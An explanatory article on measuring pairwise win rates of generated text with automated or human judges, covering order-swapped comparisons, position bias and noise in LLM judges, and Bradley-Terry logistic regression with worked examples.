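# Pairwise Win-Rate Evaluation of Generated Text with Order-Swapped Comparisons and Logistic Regression

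## What is a pairwise win rate, and why use one for stories and other open-ended text?

Pairwise win-rate evaluation measures which language model, prompt or sampling setting writes better text when no answer key exists. A judge reads two texts written for the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate of one source against another is the share of these comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half. For most of the method's history the judges were human readers. Since 2023 researchers have often used an automated judge, which is a language model prompted to pick the better text.

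Pairwise comparison suits text that can't be marked right or wrong. A program can check a sum against the known answer, and early machine translation metrics counted the words a translation shared with a reference version. Word overlap is a poor measure for stories, because two good stories written from the same prompt may share almost no words. Human raters also have trouble scoring stories on a scale. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that good stories vary too widely for raters to agree on which best and worst stories should define the ends of the scale.

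A candidate is one model run under one setting. A setting is anything besides the model that the evaluator varies when generating text, such as the wording of the prompt or the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely next one.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model writes better stories at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.7. Candidate A is the model at 0.7, and candidate B is the model at 1.0. Both receive the prompt "Write a 500-word story about a piano tuner who finds something inside a client's piano," and the two stories they write form a pair. In A's story, the tuner finds a wedding ring and returns it to a weeping widow. In B's, the tuner finds a sheaf of unpaid bills, puts them back and charges half price.

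The evaluator sends the prompt and both stories to the automated judge with an instruction. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a typical example, in which the judge must pick the better of two responses to the same question and may declare a tie only if they are "truly indistinguishable". The judge answers A, B or TIE and adds a confidence rating. The paper also includes an instruction for scoring a single response, in which the judge gives an integer from 0 to 100 after considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Accuracy hardly applies to fiction, so an evaluator of stories has to write other criteria or leave "better" undefined, and the choice affects what the experiment measures.

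The judge replies "B", a verdict that scores 1 for candidate B and 0 for candidate A. The evaluator then shows the judge the same pair in the opposite order, because many judges favor one position regardless of the text in it, and moves on to the next prompt. Some experiments collect finer verdicts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had judges use five grades from clear loss to clear win, then collapsed these to 0, ½ and 1 to compute win rates.

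### What the win rate averages over

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, gives a definition that separates the quantity itself from any one experiment's estimate of it. Draw a prompt at random from the kind of prompts that matter. Let A and B each write a text for it, and let Y be 1 if A's text is better, ½ if the two are equally good and 0 if B's is better. The win rate is the expected value of Y:

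θ(A, B) = E[Y] = P(A's text is better) + ½ × P(the two are equally good)

Sood's formula assumes a trusted standard for deciding which output is better, such as human preference scores. An experiment with an automated judge estimates the same expression using the judge's verdicts instead. If A wins on 112 of 200 prompts, loses on 76 and ties on 12, counting each tie as half a win gives A an estimated win rate of (112 + 6)/200 = 0.59 and B a win rate of 0.41.

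The expectation is over prompts, the texts the candidates produce for them, opponents if there are several, and the judge's verdicts. Changing any of these changes the quantity that 0.59 estimates.

Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, contains 500 user queries about topics such as software, mathematics and logic, and 250 requests for creative writing. Creative writing therefore makes up only a third of the overall win rate, so a candidate that writes better stories than its opponent can still lose overall if its code is worse.

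The texts matter as well. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a text generator as a lottery within a lottery: one draw picks the prompt, and a second picks one text out of all those the candidate might have written for it. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports what happens when the second draw changes. GPT-4o judged several models' answers to 500 questions from real chats, in one condition with each model sampling independently and in the other with the models sharing the same random numbers. Win rates were generally lower with shared random numbers, and the ranking of the models changed. (Two opponents' win rates can fall together only if ties earn nothing, so these are not quite win rates in Sood's sense.)

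Pooling comparisons from different judges can hide disagreement between them. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes two tasters who compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each taster comparing every two diets five times. The first taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooled over both tasters, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is close to even.

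### Probability, odds and log-odds

Win rates are awkward to add up. If a better prompt lifts one candidate from 50% to 58%, the same improvement cannot lift another from 95% to 103%. Statisticians get round this by moving to a scale without ends. If p is the probability of winning, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The logistic function turns log-odds x back into a probability:

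p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.34 | 1.40 | 58% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% |

Changing the sign of the log-odds swaps the chances of winning and losing, so log-odds of 1 give a 73% win rate and log-odds of −1 give 27%. The better prompt adds 0.34 to the log-odds, which raises the first candidate's win rate from 50% to 58% and the second's from 95% to about 96%.

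The Bradley-Terry model assigns each candidate a score and sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the two candidates' scores. A candidate with a score of 1 beats one with a score of 0 in about 73% of comparisons. A logistic regression can estimate the scores from a set of verdicts.

### One baseline or a pool of opponents

Under the model, a win rate depends on the opponent, so it should be reported with the opponent named. Suppose a candidate has a score of 1 and three opponents have scores of 0, 1 and 3. The candidate beats them 73%, 50% and 12% of the time. Its win rate is 73% against the first opponent alone, but 45% against the pool if it meets each opponent equally often. Adding another strong opponent would lower the pool figure further, even though the candidate's writing stayed the same.

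Evaluators tend to use a single baseline because it requires fewer comparisons. Comparing 22 models with one another takes 231 pairings, while comparing 21 of them with the remaining one takes 21. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran all 231 pairings on 750 prompts with five automated judges, for 866,250 comparisons, and then checked how well a ranking against each single baseline reproduced the full one. Mid-ranked models made the best baselines. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, made the worst, because it beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts could not help rank the other models. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Agreement with human rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (where 1 means identical order), rose by 0.18 to 0.31 when the best baseline replaced the worst, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 when the best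 judge replaced the worst with all pairings in use.

### From handwriting samples to language models

The statistics behind pairwise win rates date to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting and of English compositions. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes varies slightly from one viewing to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value, and that the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. The better specimen nearly always wins when the two are far apart in quality, but this variation often reverses the order when they are close, so the proportion of wins can measure the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, where impressions of every specimen vary equally and independently, a win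 rate of 73% puts two specimens about 0.87 standard deviations of a single specimen's impressions apart.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, using a logistic curve instead of Thurstone's normal one. Bradley later credited the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929. He also noted that the logistic and normal versions give very similar results in practice.

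Alastair Pollitt brought the method into English examination research in the 1990s (Bramley and Oates, 2010, *Rank ordering and paired comparisons*). It was attractive there because examiners' personal standards cancel out. A severe examiner may give two essays a B where a lenient one gives both an A, but they can still agree on which essay is better. Researchers at Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, later tried the method on history answers and found that paired comparison, ranking and ordinary marking put the answers in highly consistent orders (Holmes, Black and Morin, *Rank ordering versus marking*).

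Language models began to replace human judges in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. No More Marking, a company that sells comparative judgement to schools, later used language models to assess pupils' writing. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes large, inexplicable errors when the models first marked writing against a rubric, and better results once they compared two pieces instead.

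### Comparing versus scoring

Instead of comparing pairs, an evaluator could have the judge score every story from 0 to 100 and average the scores, but the gap between two scores can depend on what else is being judged. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, quotes two food researchers who called the scoring scale a "rubber yardstick" because a wide gap between two samples' scores would shrink when a third, better sample was added.

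Scores from automated judges also bunch together. Sood analysed 480 chatbot responses that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had scored from 0 to 1, using scores from the stronger GPT-5 as the reference. The small model gave 61% of the responses exactly 0.85. Its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39, but when it scored two responses differently, it put them in the same order as GPT-5 in 73.6% of cases. Sood concludes that such a judge is more useful for comparing responses than for giving them absolute scores.

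That evidence is weaker than it looks. Sood's comparisons subtract one score from another, and the small model scored each response separately. In the cleaner part of the data, 49 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt, 23 pairs tied and the judge ordered 22 of the other 26 correctly. But 18 of those 22 pairs included a candidate labelled "unhelpful", and the judge ordered only four of the remaining eight untied pairs correctly. The analysis is a good reason to trust the order of scores more than their level, but it doesn't show whether reading two texts side by side improves the judgement.

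Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 school essays that 17 examiners had each marked and that other examiners had compared in pairs in an earlier exercise. They replaced every real comparison with a mock one, in which the essay with the higher mark from a given examiner won. The mock comparisons predicted the pupils' other English results at least as well as the real ones did. This suggests that the benefit came from pooling many judgements in a statistical model. In schools, comparison is also meant to cancel out differences in severity between examiners, but that argument carries less weight when a single automated judge does all the judging.

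*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge text better by comparing two answers or by scoring each one separately, and found that it depended on the texts. On ordinary chatbot answers, GPT-4o matched human preferences 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring. Scoring did better on pairs in which one answer looked polished but disobeyed the instruction. On those pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo was correct 52% of the time when scoring and 36% when comparing, while GPT-4o was correct 88% and 86% of the time. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the judge's written explanation had correctly described the weaknesses of the text it preferred. The loss from comparing was small for the strongest of these judges, all of which are now old, but surface polish is still a concern with fiction.

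Comparison also discards information. Sood acknowledges that a win rate doesn't show whether wins were narrow or large, and that anyone who needs an absolute threshold must use a different measure. A 59 to 41 split can occur between two dull candidates or two brilliant ones. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that people may reasonably reject a system that wins more than half its comparisons if its losses are catastrophic. For example, a candidate whose stories are slightly better six times in ten and gibberish the other four has a win rate of 60%.

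A forced choice can produce a winner even when the judge rates two texts almost equally. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired answers scores that differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, with no significant difference overall. The same models still picked winners when they had to choose, and when the scores were nearly equal, they often reversed their choices on repeated trials. Allowing ties partly fixes this, and the ties are also informative. In Sood's data, the judge gave equal scores to 12 of 14 pairs when the opponent was a "clone" of the baseline, and to 2 of 20 when it was the "unhelpful" candidate.

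## Why show every pair in both orders?

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor the first or second slot regardless of the text in it. An evaluator can't detect this bias by showing a pair only once. The judge preferred the story about the unpaid bills when it was in the second slot, but from that verdict alone, the evaluator can't tell whether the judge chose it for its text or its position.

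*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the judge's log-odds of picking text A equal A's advantage in quality plus a position effect when A comes first, and minus that effect when A comes second. If A is only shown first, a judge that strongly favors the first slot looks the same as one that strongly prefers A. With both orders, half the sum of the two log-odds gives the quality advantage, and half their difference gives the position effect.

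### The four outcomes of a swapped pair

Take an invented example. A judge compares 100 pairs of stories by candidates A and B, sees each pair in both orders and must always name a winner. The two verdicts on a pair can combine in four ways:

| Winner with A in the first slot | Winner with A in the second slot | Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Text A wins twice | 38 |
| B | B | Text B wins twice | 22 |
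| A | B | The first slot wins twice | 30 |
| B | A | The second slot wins twice | 10 |

A wins 68 of the 100 showings in which its text comes first (38 + 30) and 48 of the 100 in which it comes second (38 + 10). An evaluator who always put A first would report a comfortable win for A, while one who always put A second would report a narrow loss. Over both orders, A wins 116 of 200 showings, or 58%.

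Order consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same text in both orders, here 60%. A's win rates in the two orders are 0.75 and −0.08 in log-odds. If all 100 pairs were equally well matched, A would have a quality advantage of 0.34 and the first slot a position effect of 0.42 under Zhang and colleagues' algebra, so position would matter slightly more than the difference in quality between the candidates.

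### What to do with the inconsistent pairs

For 40 of the 100 pairs, the judge picked a different text when the order was swapped. Some evaluators average the two verdicts, so an inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each text. A's win rate is then (38 + 20)/100 = 58%. This estimates how often the judge would pick A's text if a coin toss decided the order. The position effect favors A in one order and B in the other, but averaging cancels it exactly only when the texts are evenly matched.

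Others call an inconsistent pair a tie. If the judge must name a winner, the result is again 58%. The two rules can give different results when the judge may declare ties itself. If it picks A in one order and declares a tie in the other, averaging gives A three quarters of a win and the tie rule gives it half. Calling a pair a tie also implies that the judge found the texts equally good. In the example, 40 pairs would be called ties, but in 30 of them the judge picked whichever text came first, so it may have had a mild preference in some pairs that the position effect overrode.

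Dropping inconsistent pairs leaves 60, of which A wins 38, or 63%. Unlike the 58% figure, which covers all pairs, this estimates A's win rate only on pairs where order doesn't change this judge's verdict, and the judge's own weaknesses determine which pairs those are. Dropping also exaggerates the winner's lead. The averaged win rate's distance from 50% equals the distance after dropping multiplied by order consistency (8 points = 13.3 points × 0.6), so dropping moves the rate further from 50% whenever the judge is inconsistent and the candidates are not exactly level.

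The exaggeration can hide large differences between experiments. Suppose that in another 100 pairs A wins twice in 19, B wins twice in 11, and the judge's two verdicts disagree in 70. Dropping the inconsistent pairs again gives A 63%, although the verdicts now agree in fewer than a third of the pairs. Averaging gives 54%. The averaged win rate is the better headline number for most purposes, and the four counts should appear beside it so that readers can compute the other versions.

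### One random order or both?

Showing each pair in both orders takes twice as many judge calls as showing it once. With 200 calls, the evaluator could instead generate 200 pairs and show each once, in random order. The position effect would still average out over many pairs, because each candidate has the same chance of appearing first, and the evaluator would sample twice as many stories.

If the only goal is to estimate the win rate, showing 200 independent pairs once each, in an order chosen by coin toss, does slightly better in the example than showing 100 in both orders. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically is from its long-run value, is about 3.5 percentage points for the 200 pairs and 3.8 for the 100. Showing both orders helps when pairs are scarce, perhaps because human readers must judge the same stories or because long stories are expensive to generate.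 With only 100 pairs available, showing each in one random order gives a standard error of 4.9 points, and showing each in both orders reduces it to 3.8.

If a coin toss decides the order of each pair, the evaluator also can't tell which pairs the judge would have decided differently in the other order, and so can't measure order consistency. Comparing A's win rate in the first slot with its win rate in the second would still give the average position effect, though somewhat less precisely than swapping does. A sensible compromise is to use both orders when trying out a new judge or instruction, and to consider single random orders for a large experiment once the judge's behavior is known. Putting the same candidate first every time also saves money, but it leaves the whole position effect in the win rate.

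### Testing for position bias

Each slot wins once in a consistent pair, so these pairs provide no evidence about which slot the judge favors. The test therefore uses only the 40 inconsistent pairs. If the judge favored neither slot, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go to the first slot or the second, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10, in either direction, would be about 0.002. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

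A common shortcut for detecting position bias is to pool all the verdicts. The first slot won 120 of 200 showings, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.6% of the time. But the pooled test treats the two verdicts on a pair as independent, and pairs in which the same text wins in both orders dilute the imbalance among the others.

Data from pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* show how much the choice of test can matter. The package uses language models to compare pieces of writing, and its documentation describes an experiment on 20 short samples of student writing, which make 190 pairs. The models judged every pair in both orders under five different instructions. The documentation gives the share of consistent pairs and the share of showings that the first slot won, which is enough to work out the direction of the reversals. With one instruction,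 GPT-5.1 was consistent on 162 pairs, and the first slot won 162 of 380 showings. Each consistent pair gives the first slot exactly one win, so these pairs account for all 162 wins, and the second slot won both showings of the other 28 pairs.

The pooled test in the documentation gives this result a p-value of 0.005, while the paired test gives 1 in 134 million. For Claude Opus 4.5 under the same instruction, the second slot won in both orders for 18 pairs, and the first slot did so for 2. The pooled p-value is 0.11, which an evaluator would normally read as no clear evidence of bias, but the paired p-value is 0.0004.

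### How large position bias is in practice

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest measurements, with over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges. The judges compared answers from about 40 sources on chatbot questions from MT-Bench and software tasks from DevBench. On each benchmark, one answer in each pair came from a fixed baseline, and each judge compared every pair in both orders. On MT-Bench, order consistency was 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 76% for GPT-4o, and 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

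A judge's consistency on one kind of text poorly predicted its consistency on another. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favored the second slot on DevBench, and its consistency there fell to 23%, so an evaluator who dropped inconsistent pairs would have discarded more than three quarters of the data. GPT-4 showed almost no preference between slots on MT-Bench and a mild preference for the first slot on DevBench. Text length was only weakly related to consistency.

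The difference in quality between the answers mattered most for consistency. Shi and colleagues measured this gap by how far a candidate's win rate lay from 50%, counting inconsistent pairs as ties. Consistency was lowest for evenly matched candidates and rose as the gap widened. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because counting an inconsistent pair as a tie pulls the win rate toward 50%. A judge with 60% consistency can't give any candidate a win rate above 80%, however good its texts are.

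Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, avoided this circularity by building the quality gap into the texts. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, and the hard set came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen judges then compared every pair of answers within a set, in both orders. A judgment also counted as inconsistent if the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

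| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy set | Inconsistent pairs, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Comparing two temperatures or two prompts for one model is similar to judging the hard set, because the same model writes both texts. The inconsistency is therefore likely to be closer to the right-hand column than to figures from leaderboards that compare strong models with weak ones. Judges can be even less consistent than that. In a separate check on 1,120 answer pairs, Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76%, Qwen3 4B on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%.

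The team also ran the test on 20 graduate students, with different students judging the two orders of each pair. Their judgments were inconsistent on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones, rates that look similar to those of a good automated judge. The human rates include ordinary disagreement between readers, so they don't measure how often one reader would choose a different text after a swap.

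An inconsistency rate measures how often a judge's verdict changes with the order, but not which slot benefits. Zhang and colleagues counted the direction for three judges comparing summaries from the SummEval dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in the two orders on 908 pairs. The second slot won in both orders in 794 of these pairs and the first slot in one. The other 113 followed different patterns, such as a tie in one order and a winner in the other. For GPT-4o mini, the second slot won in both orders in 273 pairs and the first slot in 27. DeepSeek V4 Flash was far more balanced, with 68 pairs for the second slot and 38 for the first.

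Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to these verdicts. Its estimates imply a position effect of about −4.7 log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value means the judge favors the second slot. If two summaries were equally good and ties weren't allowed, a judge with that effect would pick the second one about 99% of the time. GPT-4o mini would pick it about 76% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Flash about 55%.

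Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better on the student writing in the pairwiseLLM experiment, where its order consistency ranged from 86% to 94%. Those samples ran from a few halting sentences to polished academic prose, so many of the pairs were easy. Across all 75 combinations of judge and instruction, consistency ranged from 77% to 95%, and the second slot won more often in 63 of them. The following counts, worked out from the published shares, show how the direction can change with the instruction:

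| Judge | What the instruction asks for | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Mentally shuffle the samples | 0 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mentally shuffle the samples | 23 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mentally shuffle the samples | 24 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Assess each sample independently, then compare | 2 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Argue for each sample in turn | 30 | 1 |
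| DeepSeek-R1 | Look for flaws in each sample | 14 | 15 |

The shuffling instruction also told the judge to ignore the order of the samples, but this evidently didn't work. With the same wording, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro showed complete position biases in opposite directions, and DeepSeek-V3's bias reversed when the wording changed. An evaluator therefore has to measure the position effect with the experiment's own judge, instruction and texts, and can't subtract an estimate taken from another study.

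The two DeepSeek-R1 rows have almost the same order consistency, 84% and 85%. In one, nearly every reversal favored the first slot, while in the other the reversals split evenly. Order consistency measures only how often the order changes the verdict, so checking whether the judge favors one slot also requires counting the reversals toward each.

### Position bias and random noise

An even split can arise because some verdicts are close to random. A language model usually samples its words, so a judge may give different answers to identical requests. Random reversals should favor both slots about equally, whereas reversals caused by a position effect mostly favor one slot. If noise alone explained the 40 inconsistent pairs in the invented example, about 20 would go to each slot. The surplus of 20 pairs for the first slot points to a position effect, but we can't tell from the counts how much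 of the remaining inconsistency is noise.

Repeating a request without changing the order measures the noise directly. Ayyagari (2026) asked each of four judges for the same verdicts ten times in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. The verdicts varied even at a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, possibly because servers process requests in changing batches. Between two runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark.

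In a smaller trial on 80 prompts, Ayyagari ran ten repeats in each order. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2.86% of verdicts changed between runs in one order and 2.89% in the other. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6.2% and 7.6% changed. The same candidate won overall in every run, in both orders. This is reassuring for this comparison, but the candidates were Gemini 2.5 Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, and a clear difference in quality can outweigh a position effect. In the main experiment, the baseline's text always came first, so those win rates include any position effect each judge had.

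Repeating identical requests doesn't test whether a judge is fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever changed its verdict on identical Arena-Hard requests, yet it overwhelmingly favored the second slot when comparing SummEval summaries. Shi and colleagues found the same combination within MT-Bench. Over three repeats at a temperature of 1, GPT-4o's verdicts were practically the same every time, but it gave contradictory verdicts on 24% of pairs when the order was swapped. Noise can account for very little of that. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) uses a neutral note as a different kind of control. The odds of a changed verdict were 4.7 times as high after a change of position as after the note was added.

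Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tested a judge on poems, which are closer to fiction. GPT-4.1 mini, at a temperature of 0.1, compared 100 famous short poems with one another in both orders, for a total of 4,950 pairs. It was inconsistent on 39.01% of pairs in the first run, 38.95% in the second and 39.03% in the third. If every pair had a fresh 39% chance of inconsistency in each run, the rate would typically move by about 0.7 points. The actual rates varied much less, which suggests that the judge made largely the same contradictory choices each time.

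Li also tried to estimate how often the judge picks the worse text. In the simplest version of the model, the judge errs with the same probability ε in either order, so it contradicts itself with probability 2ε(1−ε). A second version allows one error rate when the better text comes first, ε₊, and another when it comes second, ε₋. The chances of the two inconsistent outcomes are then:

P(the first slot wins twice) = (1−ε₊)ε₋

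P(the second slot wins twice) = ε₊(1−ε₋)

Li merges these outcomes into a single "no winner" category, which makes the two error rates interchangeable, and then uses repeated comparisons to tell them apart. Keeping the four counts separate would also distinguish them. For the invented example, the formulas give an error rate of about 16% when the better text comes first and 36% when it comes second.

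However, the model fits the poems poorly. Li's best estimate of ε for GPT-4.1 mini was 13%, which implies that 23% of pairs should be inconsistent, but the judge was inconsistent on 39%. A likely reason is that the model assumes the same error rate for every pair, while real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The idea of an error is also doubtful for famous poems, since there may be no fact about which of two poems is better.

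Experiments that randomize the order of the answers from one repeat to the next mix random noise with position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran 50 trials on each of 29 questions with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, and found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts departed from the majority verdict for their question. Each judge gave the same verdict in every trial on more than a quarter of the questions, but on one question 56% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts departed from the majority. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The order of the answers varied between trials, so a judge that always chose the first slot could look very noisy without being random.

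The same paper reports that GPT-4o mini favored the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, but this is weak evidence of position bias. The first answer, labeled A, always came from GPT-4o mini itself, and the second came from GPT-4o. As the paper acknowledges, GPT-4o mini would produce the same count if it preferred its own writing.

An evaluator can separate noise from position bias by showing each pair twice in each order. Two judgments of a pair in the same order differ only through randomness, so their disagreement rate is the rate to expect between orders from a judge with no position bias. Any further disagreement between the orders comes from the swap. This doubles the number of comparisons again, but testing a subset of the pairs is usually enough to show whether noise is a serious problem.

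Repeating a comparison in one order doesn't replace swapping the order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. But if a judge reliably prefers whichever of two stories comes first, it will pick the same story in all 11 trials in one order and the other story in all 11 trials with the order swapped.

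## How does a logistic regression separate the effects of models and settings?

With two candidates, an evaluator can separate quality from position by hand, using one candidate's win rate in each slot. Most experiments have more candidates. Three models at four temperatures, for example, make 12 candidates and 66 possible pairings, and the evaluator usually wants to know how temperature affects quality as well as which candidate is best. A logistic regression expresses the log-odds of each verdict as a sum of effects, and the software estimates these effects together by finding the values that best fit all the verdicts.

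### One row per verdict

The data table has one row for each verdict, so a pair shown in both orders takes up two rows. Each row keeps the texts in the order in which the judge saw them. The outcome is 1 if the judge picked the text in the first slot and 0 if it picked the other. Every candidate has its own column, which contains +1 if that candidate wrote the first text, −1 if it wrote the second and 0 if it wrote neither. When candidate i is in the first slot and candidate j in the second, the model is:

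log-odds(first slot wins) = b + sᵢ − sⱼ

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the candidates' scores, and b is the intercept, a constant that appears in every row. Swapping the two texts reverses the signs of the scores but does not change b, so b is the position effect.

Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score would leave all the log-odds unchanged. Analysts therefore usually set one candidate's score to 0 and measure the others relative to it. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the BradleyTerry2 package for the R statistics language, shows this with citations among four statistics journals. Changing the reference journal raises every score by 0.48 but keeps the differences between journals the same.

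Without the intercept, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver added the order term in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give taste testing as an example of where it is needed, because tasters may prefer a sample simply because it came first. They write the probability that i wins from the first position as:

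P(i wins) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

The π's are the candidates' strengths, and γ is the advantage of coming first. The odds of a win are γπᵢ/πⱼ, so the log-odds are log γ + log πᵢ − log πⱼ. This is the regression above with b = log γ and each score equal to log π, so ordinary logistic regression software can fit the model.

In sport, the same term measures home advantage. In the BradleyTerry2 example, seven baseball teams play one another home and away, and the home team corresponds to the text in the first slot. The estimated home advantage is 0.30 log-odds, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. Milwaukee's score is 1.62 above Baltimore's, so the model gives Milwaukee an 87% chance of beating Baltimore at home and a 79% chance away.

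A single intercept, b, gives every candidate the same benefit from the first slot. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) questions this assumption for chess, where stronger players may benefit more from playing white. If a judge's position effect varies from pair to pair, b is a kind of average of these effects.

### The two-candidate example by hand

In the invented example of 100 swapped pairs, A won 68 times from the first slot and 48 times from the second. B was in the first slot for the second set of showings, so the first slot won 52 of those. With B's score set to 0, only A's column is needed:

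| Text in the first slot | A's column | Verdicts | First slot wins | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 100 | 68 | 0.754 |
| B | −1 | 100 | 52 | 0.080 |

Under the model, b + s = 0.754 and b − s = 0.080, where b is the position effect and s is A's score. Solving these gives a position effect of 0.417 and a quality advantage for A of 0.337, which matches the earlier solution. A would win about 58% of comparisons if the judge had no position effect, and being first multiplies a text's odds of winning by 1.52.

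Two unknowns can match two win rates exactly. Larger experiments have more win rates than coefficients, so the software uses maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Butler and Whelan explain that, with these coefficients, each candidate's expected number of wins across its comparisons equals the number it actually won. The expected number of wins for the first slot also equals the actual number.

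Some evaluators list the same candidate first in every row of the table and record whether it won, regardless of the order in which the judge saw the two texts. The intercept then measures that candidate's advantage, and estimating the position effect requires a separate column coded +1 or −1 for display order.

### Models crossed with settings

Suppose an evaluator tests models M and N at a low and a high temperature. That makes four candidates, and the evaluator could simply estimate a score for each. To find out what the temperature does, it is more convenient to build the scores from columns that describe the candidates:

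s = 0.60 × (model M) + 0.25 × (high temperature) − 0.35 × (model M at high temperature)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise, and the coefficients are invented. N at low temperature is the reference, with a score of 0. Each row of the data then contains the first text's value minus the second's. Leaving out the position effect, the six possible pairings look like this:

| First text | Second text | Model | Temperature | Interaction | Log-odds | First text wins |
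|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, low | N, low | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 64.6% |
| N, high | N, low | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| M, high | M, low | 0 | +1 | +1 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| M, high | N, high | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.25 | 56.2% |
| M, high | N, low | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| M, low | N, high | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.35 | 58.7% |

The last coefficient is an interaction, which measures how much the effect of temperature differs between the models. Raising the temperature adds 0.25 to N's score, so N's high-temperature stories beat its low-temperature ones 56% of the time. For M, the interaction of −0.35 makes the change 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10, so the high-temperature stories win 47.5% of the time. An evaluator who wanted the best stories would run M at the low temperature.

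In the regression output, the high-temperature effect of 0.25 applies only to model N, and the 0.60 for model M is its lead at low temperature only. At high temperature, that lead falls to 0.25.

Another common coding describes each text with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses it for comparisons between two models or two judges. Each coefficient is then half the difference between the two levels. In the example, the temperature coefficient would be 0.0375, half of the average change of 0.075 across the two models. The four scores and all six win probabilities would stay the same, so reporting the win probability for a named comparison is safer than reporting a coefficient alone.

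Leaving out the interaction changes the conclusions. If all six pairings are equally common, the regression without it would estimate the effect of high temperature at about 0.075, or a 52% win rate. The evaluator would conclude that temperature hardly matters, although high temperature helps one model and slightly hurts the other.

The win probability comes from adding up the coefficients, which are in log-odds, and then converting the total. With the position effect of 0.417 from the earlier example, M's high-temperature story has log-odds of 0.317 against its low-temperature rival from the first slot and −0.517 from the second. It would win 58% of the time in the first slot and 37% in the second. For effects near zero, each 0.04 in log-odds changes the win rate by about one percentage point.

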